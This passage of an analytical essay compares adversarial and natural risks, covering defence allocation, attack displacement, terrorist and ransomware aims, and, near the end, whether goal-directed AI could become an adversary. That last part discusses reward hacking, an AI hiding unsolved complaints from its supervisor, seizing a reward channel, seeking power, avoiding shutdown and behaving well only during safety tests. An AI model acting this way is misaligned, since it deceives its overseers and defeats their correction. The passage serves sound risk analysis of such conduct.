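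To limit what an attacker can do, the defender should divide protection so that an attack on either of the first two sites would cause the same loss. If the first site's share is *d*, this requires 100(1 − *d*) = 60*d*, which gives shares of 0.625 and 0.375. The attacker can then cause a loss of at most 37.5. The third site needs no protection, because an attack there would cause a loss of only 20. This division is slightly worse against storms, for which the expected loss rises to 31.7.

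| | Protect the first site fully | Shares of 0.625 and 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a storm | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Largest loss from a storm | 60 | 37.5 |
| Loss from an attack | 60 | 37.5 |

The example counts against the claim that adversaries cause heavier-tailed harm. If the defender plans for each hazard separately, an attack does more harm on average than a storm (37.5 against 26.7), but the worst storm does more harm than any attack (60 against 37.5). A defender who anticipates an attacker first protects the targets where an attack would do the most harm, and continues until no single target stands out, which reduces the largest losses. A defender who expects only storms has less reason to focus on the largest remaining loss.

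The effect is stronger when sites differ more. Suppose the potential losses at 10,000 sites follow a power law with a = 1.5 and a smallest loss of 1. The worst site would typically lose about 460, and an attacker who knew all the sites would choose it if nobody protected it. But the defender can identify the worst sites first and protect them. With ten units of protection, the best plan against a random hazard is to protect the ten worst sites fully, which leaves a largest loss of about 100. The best plan against an attacker spreads the ten units over the 25 worst sites, with the most for the very worst, and leaves no loss above about 54.

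This assumes that protection costs the same everywhere, although a large site probably costs more to protect. It also assumes that the defender's list of targets is complete. An attacker who finds a target the defender never considered faces no protection there.

The defender does not need to know exactly what the attacker wants, however. As the National Academies point out in the 2008 report, an attacker with a different objective can only leave the defender better off than in the worst case. The calculated worst-case loss is therefore an upper limit, which is useful because many attackers do not want to cause the greatest possible damage. But planning for the worst case can waste money if an attacker who does want that is unlikely.

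### When protection lowers the odds but not the damage

The calculation so far assumes that protection reduces the damage at a site. Guards, locks and passwords mostly make an attack less likely to succeed, without reducing the damage if it does. With the same shares, an attack on the first site would then succeed 37.5 percent of the time, and each success would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss is still 37.5, but a loss of 100 remains possible.

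The same thing happens if the defender has a single guard who can watch only one site at a time. The defender can choose the site at random each night, with a 62.5 percent chance of guarding the first and a 37.5 percent chance of guarding the second. An attacker who knows these odds, but not where the guard is tonight, can expect to cause an average loss of 37.5 at either site. The minimax theorem guarantees that a best mixture of this kind exists in a two-sided game of pure conflict, and an appendix to the 2008 National Academies report uses it to analyse defences against smallpox. The theorem concerns the average loss, while on any one night the attacker causes either the full loss or none.

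With 10,000 sites, this kind of protection still makes the tail lighter, at least if the attacker cares only about the average loss. An attack on one of the 25 worst sites succeeds with a probability of 54/x, where x is the site's potential loss, so these sites are equally attractive to him. If he picks among them at random, the chance of choosing a site with a loss above x falls as x^(−1.5), and the success rate adds another factor of 1/x. The tail exponent of his harm is therefore 2.5 instead of 1.5, up to the size of the largest site. But he could instead always attack the worst site, where he would have about a 12 percent chance of causing a loss of 460. Whether the defence removes the largest losses or only makes them less frequent depends on what the protection does and on the attacker's attitude to risk.

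Real defenders may also fall short of the best plan. *Security under Uncertainty* (2017), an experiment in which people played the defender, found that adaptive attackers were more challenging than random ones.

### Attacks that move elsewhere

In January 1973 American airports began sending all passengers through metal detectors. The economists Todd Sandler and Walter Enders have described how hijackings fell immediately, but kidnappings and other hostage-taking increased. This shift is direct evidence that the attackers adapted, but it does not show that their attacks became larger. A kidnapping usually involves fewer hostages than a hijacking.

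Attackers can switch weapons as well as targets. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, a forum post, quotes Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, as observing that an enemy who knows the opposing troops have been inoculated against anthrax can switch to smallpox or plague. The post distinguishes this from escalation, in which the attacker modifies the original agent to overcome the countermeasure. A defender can anticipate switching by comparing known agents, but will find it much harder to list modified agents that do not exist yet.

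If the attacker and the defender rank targets the same way, displacement can reduce the benefit of protection but cannot reverse it. An attacker who was already striking the most damaging target can only move to one where the loss is no greater. In the three-site example, fully protecting the first site shifts the attack to a site where the loss is 60 instead of 100.

If the attacker and defender rank targets differently, protecting a site can increase the defender's loss. Suppose the attacker most wants to destroy the third site because it is a monument, and would otherwise choose the first. The defender loses 20 if the monument is left open, but 100 if it is fully protected and the attacker turns to the first site. This gives a defender reason to leave some targets open on purpose. In a 2005 model by Vicki Bier and colleagues, the defender may likewise do best to leave some sites undefended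 even though they could be attacked, and can gain by announcing where the protection is.

Past success rates are a poor guide to how well attackers will do when a defence pushes them to another type of attack. Brown and Cox give an invented record of 2,111 attacks, in which type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B 11 percent, because elite attackers carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks and only 11 of the 1,011 type B attacks. Both elite and ordinary attackers did better with type B. Elite attackers succeeded in 91 percent of their type B attacks and 50 percent of their type A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10 percent and 5 percent. If better defences against type A led everyone to switch to type B, and these rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29 percent to 49 percent.

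The elite figure for type B comes from only 11 attacks, so it might not hold for a thousand more. The example also doesn't explain why elite attackers nearly always chose the type that failed more often. Perhaps type A did more damage when it worked. If so, switching to type B could reduce the total harm even though more attacks would succeed.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In the models above, the defender either knows what the attacker wants or plans for the worst case. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced in 2009, treats the attacker's goals and beliefs as uncertain. It is a method for advising only one side, and it does not require the two sides to reach an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

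Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the work into stages. First, the defender describes the problem from the attacker's side, including his possible actions, what he would gain from each, what he knows about the defence and what he is capable of. She then puts a probability distribution on everything she is unsure of. To predict his response to a particular defence, she draws one set of values from those distributions, works out the attacker's best choice given those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which he chooses an action is her probability for it. Finally, she compares the possible defences by their expected loss:

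expected loss of defence d = the sum, over all attacks a, of p(a | d) × L(d, a).

Here p(a | d) is the probability that the attacker chooses attack a after seeing defence d, and L(d, a) is the defender's average loss from that attack with that defence in place. A conventional assessment of the kind DHS used would replace p(a | d) with p(a), which is the same whatever the defence.

In the three-site example, suppose the attacker values the first and third sites at 100 and 20, as the defender does. The defender does not know how much he values the second, and considers every value from 30 to 90 equally likely. If she splits her protection equally between the first two sites, he always attacks the first. If she gives them shares of 0.625 and 0.375, the probability that he attacks the second is 50 percent. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 79 percent, and if she protects the first site fully,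 it is 100 percent. So the probability of an attack on the second site can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on her own decision.

Her best shares are about 0.64 and 0.36, with an expected loss of 37.4. That is almost the same as when she knew his values exactly, so her uncertainty hardly matters in this case. She could do much worse if she were wrongly certain that he wanted only the first site, because she would protect it fully and lose 60 if he attacked the second.

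The defender may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions. She might give equal probability to an attacker who looks for an equilibrium, one who follows habit, and one who assumes that she follows habit and plans accordingly. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people seldom reason more than two steps ahead in this way, except in highly structured games such as chess.

They object that ordinary game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's values and beliefs, which is unrealistic when both have reasons to hide them. They add that it tends to recommend expensive protection against an opponent who always does the most damaging thing possible. But they don't consider these objections decisive, and they show that game theory and adversarial risk analysis give the same answer when the attacker moves second and the game-theoretic model includes the defender's uncertainty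 about the attacker. In that case, adversarial risk analysis mainly contributes a procedure for choosing the probabilities.

The two approaches can differ when both sides move at once. The attacker then has to guess the defence, so the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects her to do. That depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest that the defender stop this regress when she has no more information to use, and assign a deliberately uninformative distribution there.

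Published applications include choosing convoy routes where there may be roadside bombs and protecting a ship from pirates. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) follows the same procedure, feeding simulated attack probabilities into the defender's problem and comparing the result with a game-theoretic solution. Its data are artificial, so the paper shows that the method can be carried out but not that it predicts what terrorists do.

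More recent work concerns cyberattacks. *Cyber Defense Effectiveness Evaluation for ICS Under Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates defences for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. In its model, the attacker and the defender see different signs of the network's true state, and each infers the state from those signs before choosing a strategy. The defender has to estimate the attacker's strategy from her own, possibly wrong, inference about the network. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model an attacker and a defender in the financial system.

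All these methods are hard to check. According to the National Research Council, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred. A model of the attacker makes the assumptions behind an attack probability explicit. Those assumptions may still be wrong, so it is worth comparing the answers under several kinds of attacker, as in the example of the two ports.

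### One budget for storms and attackers

Most defenders have one budget for both natural hazards and attackers. Golany and colleagues found that the two call for different allocations, and the three-site example allows a rough calculation of which should take priority. Dividing the protection between two sites leads to losses 5 higher than under the storm plan when a storm comes, but 22.5 lower when an attacker does. Dividing is therefore better whenever attacks make up more than 2 in 11 events, or about 18 percent, which includes the case of a defender who expects four storms for every attack.

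That calculation treats the number of attacks as fixed. Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier (2007), building on an exploratory model by Robert Powell, instead let the attacker choose how much effort to make. In their model, more protection can discourage the attacker because an attack is no longer worthwhile, or can lead him to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. Money spent against attacks does more good than it seems to if the attacker is discouraged, and less if he tries harder. In the latter case, protection against natural disasters, which do not respond to defences, becomes relatively more attractive.

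Some measures reduce harm whatever the cause, such as spare hospital capacity or a stock of replacement transformers. The National Research Council notes that earthquakes have proved hard to predict, so the people who manage that risk have concentrated on making buildings stronger and recovery faster. It suggests that counterterrorism might learn from this. Brown and Cox also recommend working out where investment would most improve resilience (the ability to withstand or recover from disruption) instead of asking experts to guess where the risk is greatest.

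General measures have a weakness against attackers, though. With the 10,000 sites above, cutting every loss by about a tenth would reduce the harm from a random hazard roughly as much as fully protecting the ten worst sites. But a general measure would have to cut every loss by nearly 90 percent to hold an attacker to a loss of 54 when he could otherwise cause 460. General measures do also work at sites the defender has left off the list.

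## Why attackers often do less harm than they could

Many attackers want money or publicity, or mainly want to avoid failing, whereas a defender who plans for the worst case assumes that they want to do as much damage as possible. The attacker's goal affects the second step of the argument, because searching for weak points makes large harms more common only if the attacker is looking for large harms or for something that tends to go with them.

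### Damage, gain and the chance of success

Suppose a hacker has a list of three organisations and knows what an attack on each would achieve.

| Target | Damage if it succeeds | Payment if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected damage | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | $500 million | $1 million | 5% | $25 million | $50,000 |
| Manufacturer | $5 million | $500,000 | 40% | $2 million | $200,000 |
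| Dental practice | $100,000 | $10,000 | 90% | $90,000 | $9,000 |

A hacker who wants to do damage will attack the water company, one who wants money will attack the manufacturer, and one who wants the best chance of success will attack the dental practice. Choosing a target at random would cause about $9 million of damage on average. The second and third hackers do less damage than that, although they search the list as carefully as the first.

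If payment rose in proportion to damage and every target were equally easy to attack, a hacker who wanted money would choose the same target as one who wanted to cause damage.

### Terrorists who wanted an audience

In 1975 Brian Michael Jenkins, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." According to a 2008 Los Angeles Times profile of him, some bombers of the period phoned ahead to warn potential victims, and suicide missions were rare. A RAND report explains that groups that use terrorism are usually small and weak, so they need shocking violence to make people exaggerate their strength, and that the victims themselves often mean nothing to them.

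Jenkins still held this view ten years later. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he thought a nuclear explosion, or mass killing with chemical or biological weapons, would not serve most groups' purposes. On this view, terrorists stop well short of the greatest harm they could do because more deaths would set back their cause.

Miller's *Catastrophe Update* reports that Bruce Hoffman, Jenkins's former RAND colleague, challenged the maxim almost 20 years after Jenkins coined it. Jenkins later revised it himself, saying that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. RAND's *Reflecting on the Past to Counter Future Terrorism* also quotes his view that after 11 September 2001 people could no longer rule out any scenario, however far-fetched. That remark concerns what people found plausible, so it is poor evidence of how many groups want to kill on that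 scale.

Clauset and colleagues used a database in which about two thirds of the attacks killed nobody. The essayist Gwern, in *More effective ways to kill = terrorists are stupid*, argues from such figures that either terrorists are incompetent or killing is not what matters most to them. We can't tell which from death tolls alone, so it is more informative to look at a group that clearly wanted mass death.

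### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, believed the group should hasten the end of the world. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), using interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the research at an early stage, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

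By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and near two American naval bases, spraying a liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made 450 metric tons of the liquid. Nobody fell ill, including a member who had slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria, but they came from a harmless vaccine strain, and there were no known human casualties.

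The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from the cult's two sarin attacks at 20. The subway attack barely falls within the tail that Clauset and colleagues fitted. The truck bombings at Sinjar killed far more people with conventional explosives.

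Aum wanted to do as much damage as possible, so its aims can't explain the low toll. Lack of skill explains much of it, and so does the way the cult chose its weapons. Members searched Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. They don't seem to have compared their options by how much damage each was likely to do.

Bleek also thinks the biological programme failed as much because the cult bungled it as because the task was hard, so a later group might do better. The cult kept trying after repeated failures, and within five years it had gone from harmless sprays to a deadly attack. The only other known non-state attempt to make and spread biological weapons of this kind was the anthrax letters of 2001, and two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

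### Are most terrorists inept?

Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *The Terrorism Delusion*, argue that terrorists are usually incompetent. They reviewed 50 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists targeted, or apparently targeted, the United States. The researchers who wrote up the cases mostly used words like "incompetent" and "amateurish" to describe the extremists. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, had described terrorists as relentless, patient and flexible, and said they changed their targets to exploit vulnerabilities.

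In 24 of the cases, the authorities created the plot or substantially helped it along. Only seven involved an attempt at violence without such help. Three gunmen killed 16 people in total, a driver injured nine, and three bombers killed nobody. Two of the bombers tried to destroy airliners in flight, so they intended far more harm than they caused. In a later article, Mueller put the average toll of such attacks in the United States at about seven deaths a year.

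Clauset and Woodard's estimates suggest that an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 was not especially surprising. Mueller and Stewart regard that day's attacks as an aberration that succeeded largely through luck, although they grant that the plan was clever. Even if luck explains much of the success, the estimates suggest that similar luck could recur, and counting failed plots is little help in estimating how often.

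There are other reasons to doubt that ineptitude explains the low toll. Brookings' *Why aren't Americans more resilient in the face of terrorism?* says the cause is hotly debated and could instead be domestic security or counterterrorism abroad. Police informants may also find gullible plotters more easily than careful ones, which would make plotters in general seem more inept than they are. This can't be the whole explanation, since careful plotters whom the police missed should have gone on to attack, but security may have led some of them to give up.

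The American record may also be unrepresentative. Fox News' *Awkward timing after Paris academics call terror threat overblown* reports that Mueller compared American plotters to the Three Stooges a few days after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. He was talking about the United States, so the Paris attacks don't disprove his conclusion, but they do limit how far it applies to other countries.

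The average attacker's skill may not be the right measure, because a few competent planners can direct many people who could not have planned an attack themselves. *Mumbai's Terrifying Logic* (Jenkins, 2008) calls that year's attack on Mumbai "a strategic masterstroke" by its planners and describes the gunmen as disposable.

### Why criminals leave most weak points alone

Criminals are easier to understand because they mostly want money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why so few internet users are harmed when so many are careless. About 20 percent of users had a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5 percent had an account hijacked each year.

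Their answer is that an attacker who goes after a whole population has to make a profit across all of it. His expected profit is

(1 − q) × (the sum of pᵢ × Gᵢ over everyone attacked) − C,

where q is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls victim, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C is the cost of the whole campaign.

Suppose an attacker targets a million bank customers, 1 percent of whom use their dog's name as a password. He can discover the name for one in ten of those, which gives him 1,000 accounts. If the accounts yield an average of $200 each after the bank blocks some of the thefts, he collects $200,000. But if looking for a dog's name costs him $1 per customer, he spends $1 million and loses $800,000. He would profit if he could research only the 1,000 customers whose accounts he can get into, but he can't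 tell in advance who they are.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay, he must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Attackers who gain access may still earn little from it. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

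The argument depends on the cost of each attempt. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a paper in which Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it worthwhile to attack thousands of niche programs that previously were not worth the effort. That would mean many more victims, but not necessarily larger losses in any one attack.

Florêncio and Herley also leave out attackers who want revenge or fame, or who care about one particular victim. Their explanation therefore covers most cybercrime but not the attacks that could do the most harm.

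### How ransomware groups choose victims

Ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, often attack mid-sized firms rather than the largest ones. *Three-quarters of Ransomware Attacks Target Mid-Market Firms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 73 percent of the 13,336 incidents counted by the security company Black Kite hit firms with revenues between $10 million and $1 billion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* offers a reason in its 2025 scenario of an extortion campaign: smaller firms pay less, but they may be easier to breach and attract less police attention.

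Black Kite's figure is weaker evidence than it looks because very large firms are rare. They would make up a small share of victims even if each were more likely to be attacked than a mid-sized firm. Recent trends also differ between sources. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), which also uses Black Kite's data, reports a falling share of victims with revenues above $100 million. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), based on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, shows larger companies rising from 14 to 19 percent of cases in one quarter.

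According to *STINER* (2026), the Medusa group's median ransom demand in early 2025 was $320,000, and its victims were mostly mid-sized organisations that had the money to pay but could not withstand a long shutdown. *Inside LockBit* (2025) uses the LockBit group's leaked internal database to show that the group avoids Russian victims, a limit unrelated to how much harm an attack would do.

Until recently, most extortion groups hardly chose their victims. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes 99 percent of the market as having been "purely opportunistic". Some groups have since become more selective. Silent Ransom, for example, steals sensitive files from law firms. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the group's campaign was a main reason the average payment reached $1.88 million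 in the second quarter of 2026, while the median was only $150,000. This suggests choosing victims carefully can produce a few very large payments, although the data cover only one quarter and measure the criminals' gain rather than the victims' loss.

The need for profit can also push criminals towards common-mode failures, even if they have no interest in damage for its own sake, because a flaw that more victims share gives them more targets to extort. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P group buys a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, steals data from as many users as it can, and then extorts each of them. In its first such campaign, in 2021, CL0P hit more than 100 organisations, and Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter paid.

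### The rare attacker who wants the most damage

Even if nearly all attackers want something other than damage, the few exceptions could determine the tail. Suppose 99 percent of attackers cause harm with a tail exponent of 1.5, while 1 percent seek the greatest damage and have an exponent of 0.75, as in the earlier example of unequal search. The 1 percent then cause about a quarter of the events more than 100 times the size of the smallest, more than half of those above about 460 times, and about 90 percent of those above 10,000 times. A study of only typical attackers would therefore greatly underestimate how often the largest events occur.

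The effect is smaller if the 1 percent all search equally hard. If each picks the worst of fifty sites, they cause about a third of the very large events, but the exponent stays at 1.5, as it did for the arsonist.

His lack of skill might make him succeed a tenth as often as other attackers at every size of harm. His exponent would still be 0.75, but the size above which he causes most events would rise from 460 to about 10,000 times the smallest event. But if more ambitious attacks are also harder, his exponent rises. For example, if each tenfold increase in intended harm makes success 5.6 times less likely, his exponent is 1.5, the same as everyone else's. Aum's record fits this second case better, though Aum is only one group.

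Harm can also exceed what the attacker intended, as NotPetya's may have done when it spread far beyond Ukraine. An attacker can therefore cause great harm without trying to maximize it. But an accident can spread through the same connections, so unintended harm isn't evidence that the search for weak points made the tail heavier.

### Telling aims from skill

To tell whether attackers' aims or their abilities limit the harm they do, analysts would need to know what attackers intended as well as what they achieved. A record of failed and foiled plots, with the harm each was meant to do, would show whether low tolls were intended or resulted from larger plans that failed. Seized plans and leaked databases could show which targets attackers considered and rejected. If they regularly passed over more harmful targets that they could have attacked, their aims were limiting the harm. Analysts could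 also follow groups that suddenly gained better tools and see whether their attacks became more damaging or only more profitable.

Present evidence suggests that criminals do less harm than they could mainly because of their aims, since even capable groups look for victims who will pay. Aims probably also explain much of the restraint that Jenkins saw among terrorists in the 1970s. But the tail depends on the attackers who do want many deaths, and lack of skill seems to have limited Aum and the airliner bombers more than their aims did. Better tools would remove much of that limit, but criminals who had them would still want to be paid.

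## Whether goal-directed AI would be an adversary

AI could contribute to adversarial harm in three ways. A human attacker could use it as a tool. An AI system could exploit flaws while pursuing a badly specified objective, without opposing anyone. An AI system could also treat human correction as an obstacle and plan around it.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to handle customer complaints and scores it by how many it closes. A fraudster might use a similar system to write thousands of false complaints. The company's own system might learn to close complaints without solving them, because the score doesn't measure whether the customer is satisfied. Or it might work out that a supervisor reopens such cases, and close them only while she is on holiday. The table compares these possibilities with the definition of an adversary.

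| | Chooses actions by their expected effect on the victim | Pursues ends the victim opposes | Revises its actions when the defence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker using AI | Yes, the person does | Yes | Yes |
| AI with a misspecified objective | No, by their effect on its score | Only where the score departs from what the designers want | Sometimes, by trying again or through more training |
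| AI that plans around correction | Yes, as far as people could stop it | Yes | Yes, and perhaps in advance |

### A human attacker with better tools

When a person uses AI to attack, the hostile aim is his own, so the evidence about terrorists and criminals still applies. The AI mainly makes searching easier. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of phishing. An attacker scans social media for employees who post personal details, sends each one a tailored email, and uses the passwords he collects. A model that writes one of these emails lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that teaching models to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence, and that email filters, safer browsers and staff training matter more.

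Defenders can also search for flaws. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts a more dangerous period in the short term, but a long-run advantage for defenders as AI gets better at writing secure software.

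That advantage depends on defenders using the tools. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, fully protecting the ten worst greatly reduced the largest possible loss, however well the attacker searched. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies currently lack good defences. They also recall that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Easier search could therefore make the tail lighter for well-defended organisations and heavier for the rest.

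### Optimizing the wrong objective

In a well-known example of a misspecified objective, a program learned to play a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets. It circled one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The program exploited a weak point in the scoring, even though harming someone was not part of its objective.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when optimizing a flawed score also improves what the designers care about. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the score as

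U = V + X,

where V is the true value of the output and X is the error. Their main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from people's ratings, and makes mistakes.

Developers usually limit the damage from those mistakes by penalizing the language model for departing from its original behaviour. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

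KL = the sum, over all possible answers, of P × ln(P/Q),

where Q is the probability that the original model gives an answer and P is the probability that the new one does. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. Training maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model close to the original can't go far wrong.

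That hope fails if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's scores follow a power law with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so the average is 3. A new model behaves the same way, except that 1 percent of its answers score above 1,000, instead of 0.003 percent. Its average score is about 33, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.05. If instead one answer in 100,000 scored above a million, the average would still be about 33, but the divergence would be only 0.00008. Even rarer and higher-scoring answers could raise the average to any level while the divergence shrank towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean.

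With a light tail, the same changes would produce a much larger divergence. For example, it would be about 10 for either change if the original scores were exponential with an average of 1. A limit on the divergence would then also limit how far the average score could rise.

The effect on true value depends on the source of the heavy tail. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a model can earn an enormous average score even though the original model might have given nearly all the same answers. The average true value of its answers is then no higher than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

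Kwa and colleagues get a similar result without the penalty by keeping only the answers that score above a threshold. Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answers kept then have an average true value of about 5 if the threshold is 10, and about 50 if it is 100. If the error instead follows a power law with a = 1.5, those averages are about 0.15 and 0.015, hardly better than choosing answers at random. A very high score then nearly always comes from an extreme error, just as the largest term dominates a sum of heavy-tailed terms. This version of the theorem requires true value to have a finite mean and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's.

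Independence matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a bell curve and the scores are exact, except for middling answers, whose errors follow a wider bell curve. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the scorer overrated, so raising the threshold does little for true value even though the errors are light-tailed. (They give the limiting true value as 0. On their assumptions it should be 1, the top of the middling range, but it is bounded either way.)

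They also tested two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random text, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail.

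Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for texts that Starling would score highly. The best text it found was so unlike Llama's normal output that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. Exploiting the error this way would not be worthwhile under a penalty on divergence. But the search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and both models are fairly small and date from before mid-2024.

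Light tails don't explain a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that pushing a model too far towards a reward model's preferences made its true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and true value are not independent in practice. They suggest preventing catastrophic Goodhart with a reward that has a light tail or an upper limit, but this can create a new error. For example, a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

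The theorems concern the tail of the error, not the tail of harm to the world. A text with an enormous score may be nonsense that harms nobody, and in the "catastrophic" case the model is about as good on average as the one the developers started with. The two tails would be the same if the error were itself a harm, as it might be for a trading program that developers scored only on profit and whose largest profits came from other people's losses. Otherwise, searching for high scores makes large harms more common only if large harms tend to occur with high scores, the same kind of correlation that the burglar's search for unlocked doors depended on.

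### When a system would resist correction

An AI with a misspecified objective can resist people if it understands that they are keeping it from a higher score. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017) illustrates this with Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence that maximizes the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control this number and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get higher rewards by seizing control of the channel. No real computer could run AIXI, but the example shows that an AI could oppose people without being hostile towards them.

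For a real system to become an adversary in this way, four things would have to be true:

1. It has a goal that conflicts with what people want.
2. It can predict how people will respond to what it does.
3. It searches over alternative plans and chooses by how well they serve the goal.
4. It has the means to carry out the plan it chooses.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives useful tests for the last three in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines a planner as something that uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives. He counts MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, but not a thermostat or a forest fire. Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

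AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but fails the second condition. It models only the game, so it can't consider what would happen if someone switched it off. A system meets Carlsmith's standard if it could answer such questions about as well as a person can and uses the answers in its plans.

An AI's means to act as an adversary depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Carlsmith compares an AI to a contractor who cares about his own income and not his employer's. The employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. This works only while the contractor can't hack into the account unnoticed. Similar controls could keep an AI with the wrong goals from doing much harm, but they would have to improve as the AI became more capable.

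The first condition is the most disputed. Carlsmith expects conflict because power, meaning whatever helps with many different goals, would be useful to a planner with almost any goal. An AI might try to get more computing resources or avoid being switched off, because either would help it finish its task. Long-term goals make this more likely, because they leave time for the extra power to be useful. He thinks giving systems only short-term goals might help, but expects people to want AI for long-term work such as running factories.

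Carlsmith contrasts AI that seeks power with passive dangers such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. Contamination from a meltdown may be hard to contain and remove, but it isn't trying to escape, whereas an AI that sought power would be trying to defeat the people trying to contain it. He considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer comparison, although they don't plan.

Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek power can cause harm only up to the limit of the power it already has, and won't resist when people intervene. Power-seeking could therefore raise the maximum harm, as deliberate attacks with airliners exceeded the worst aviation accident, but this does not imply a smaller tail exponent. Power-seeking could also make an AI's record misleading. If a system with the wrong goal can serve that goal better by passing a safety test, it has reason to behave well during the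 test, and its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. These personal estimates are for a much more demanding claim than that AI would meet the four conditions, because the claim also requires AI to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. A system that hid its mistakes from one supervisor would meet the definition of an adversary but do very little damage.

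A capable, goal-directed AI could be an adversary without aiming to do as much damage as possible. It would do harm when that served its goal or removed an obstacle, so its motives would be closer to a ransomware group's than to Aum Shinrikyo's. Whether its search for weak points made the largest harms more common would depend on how often great harm was the best way to achieve its goal.

### The argument from computer security

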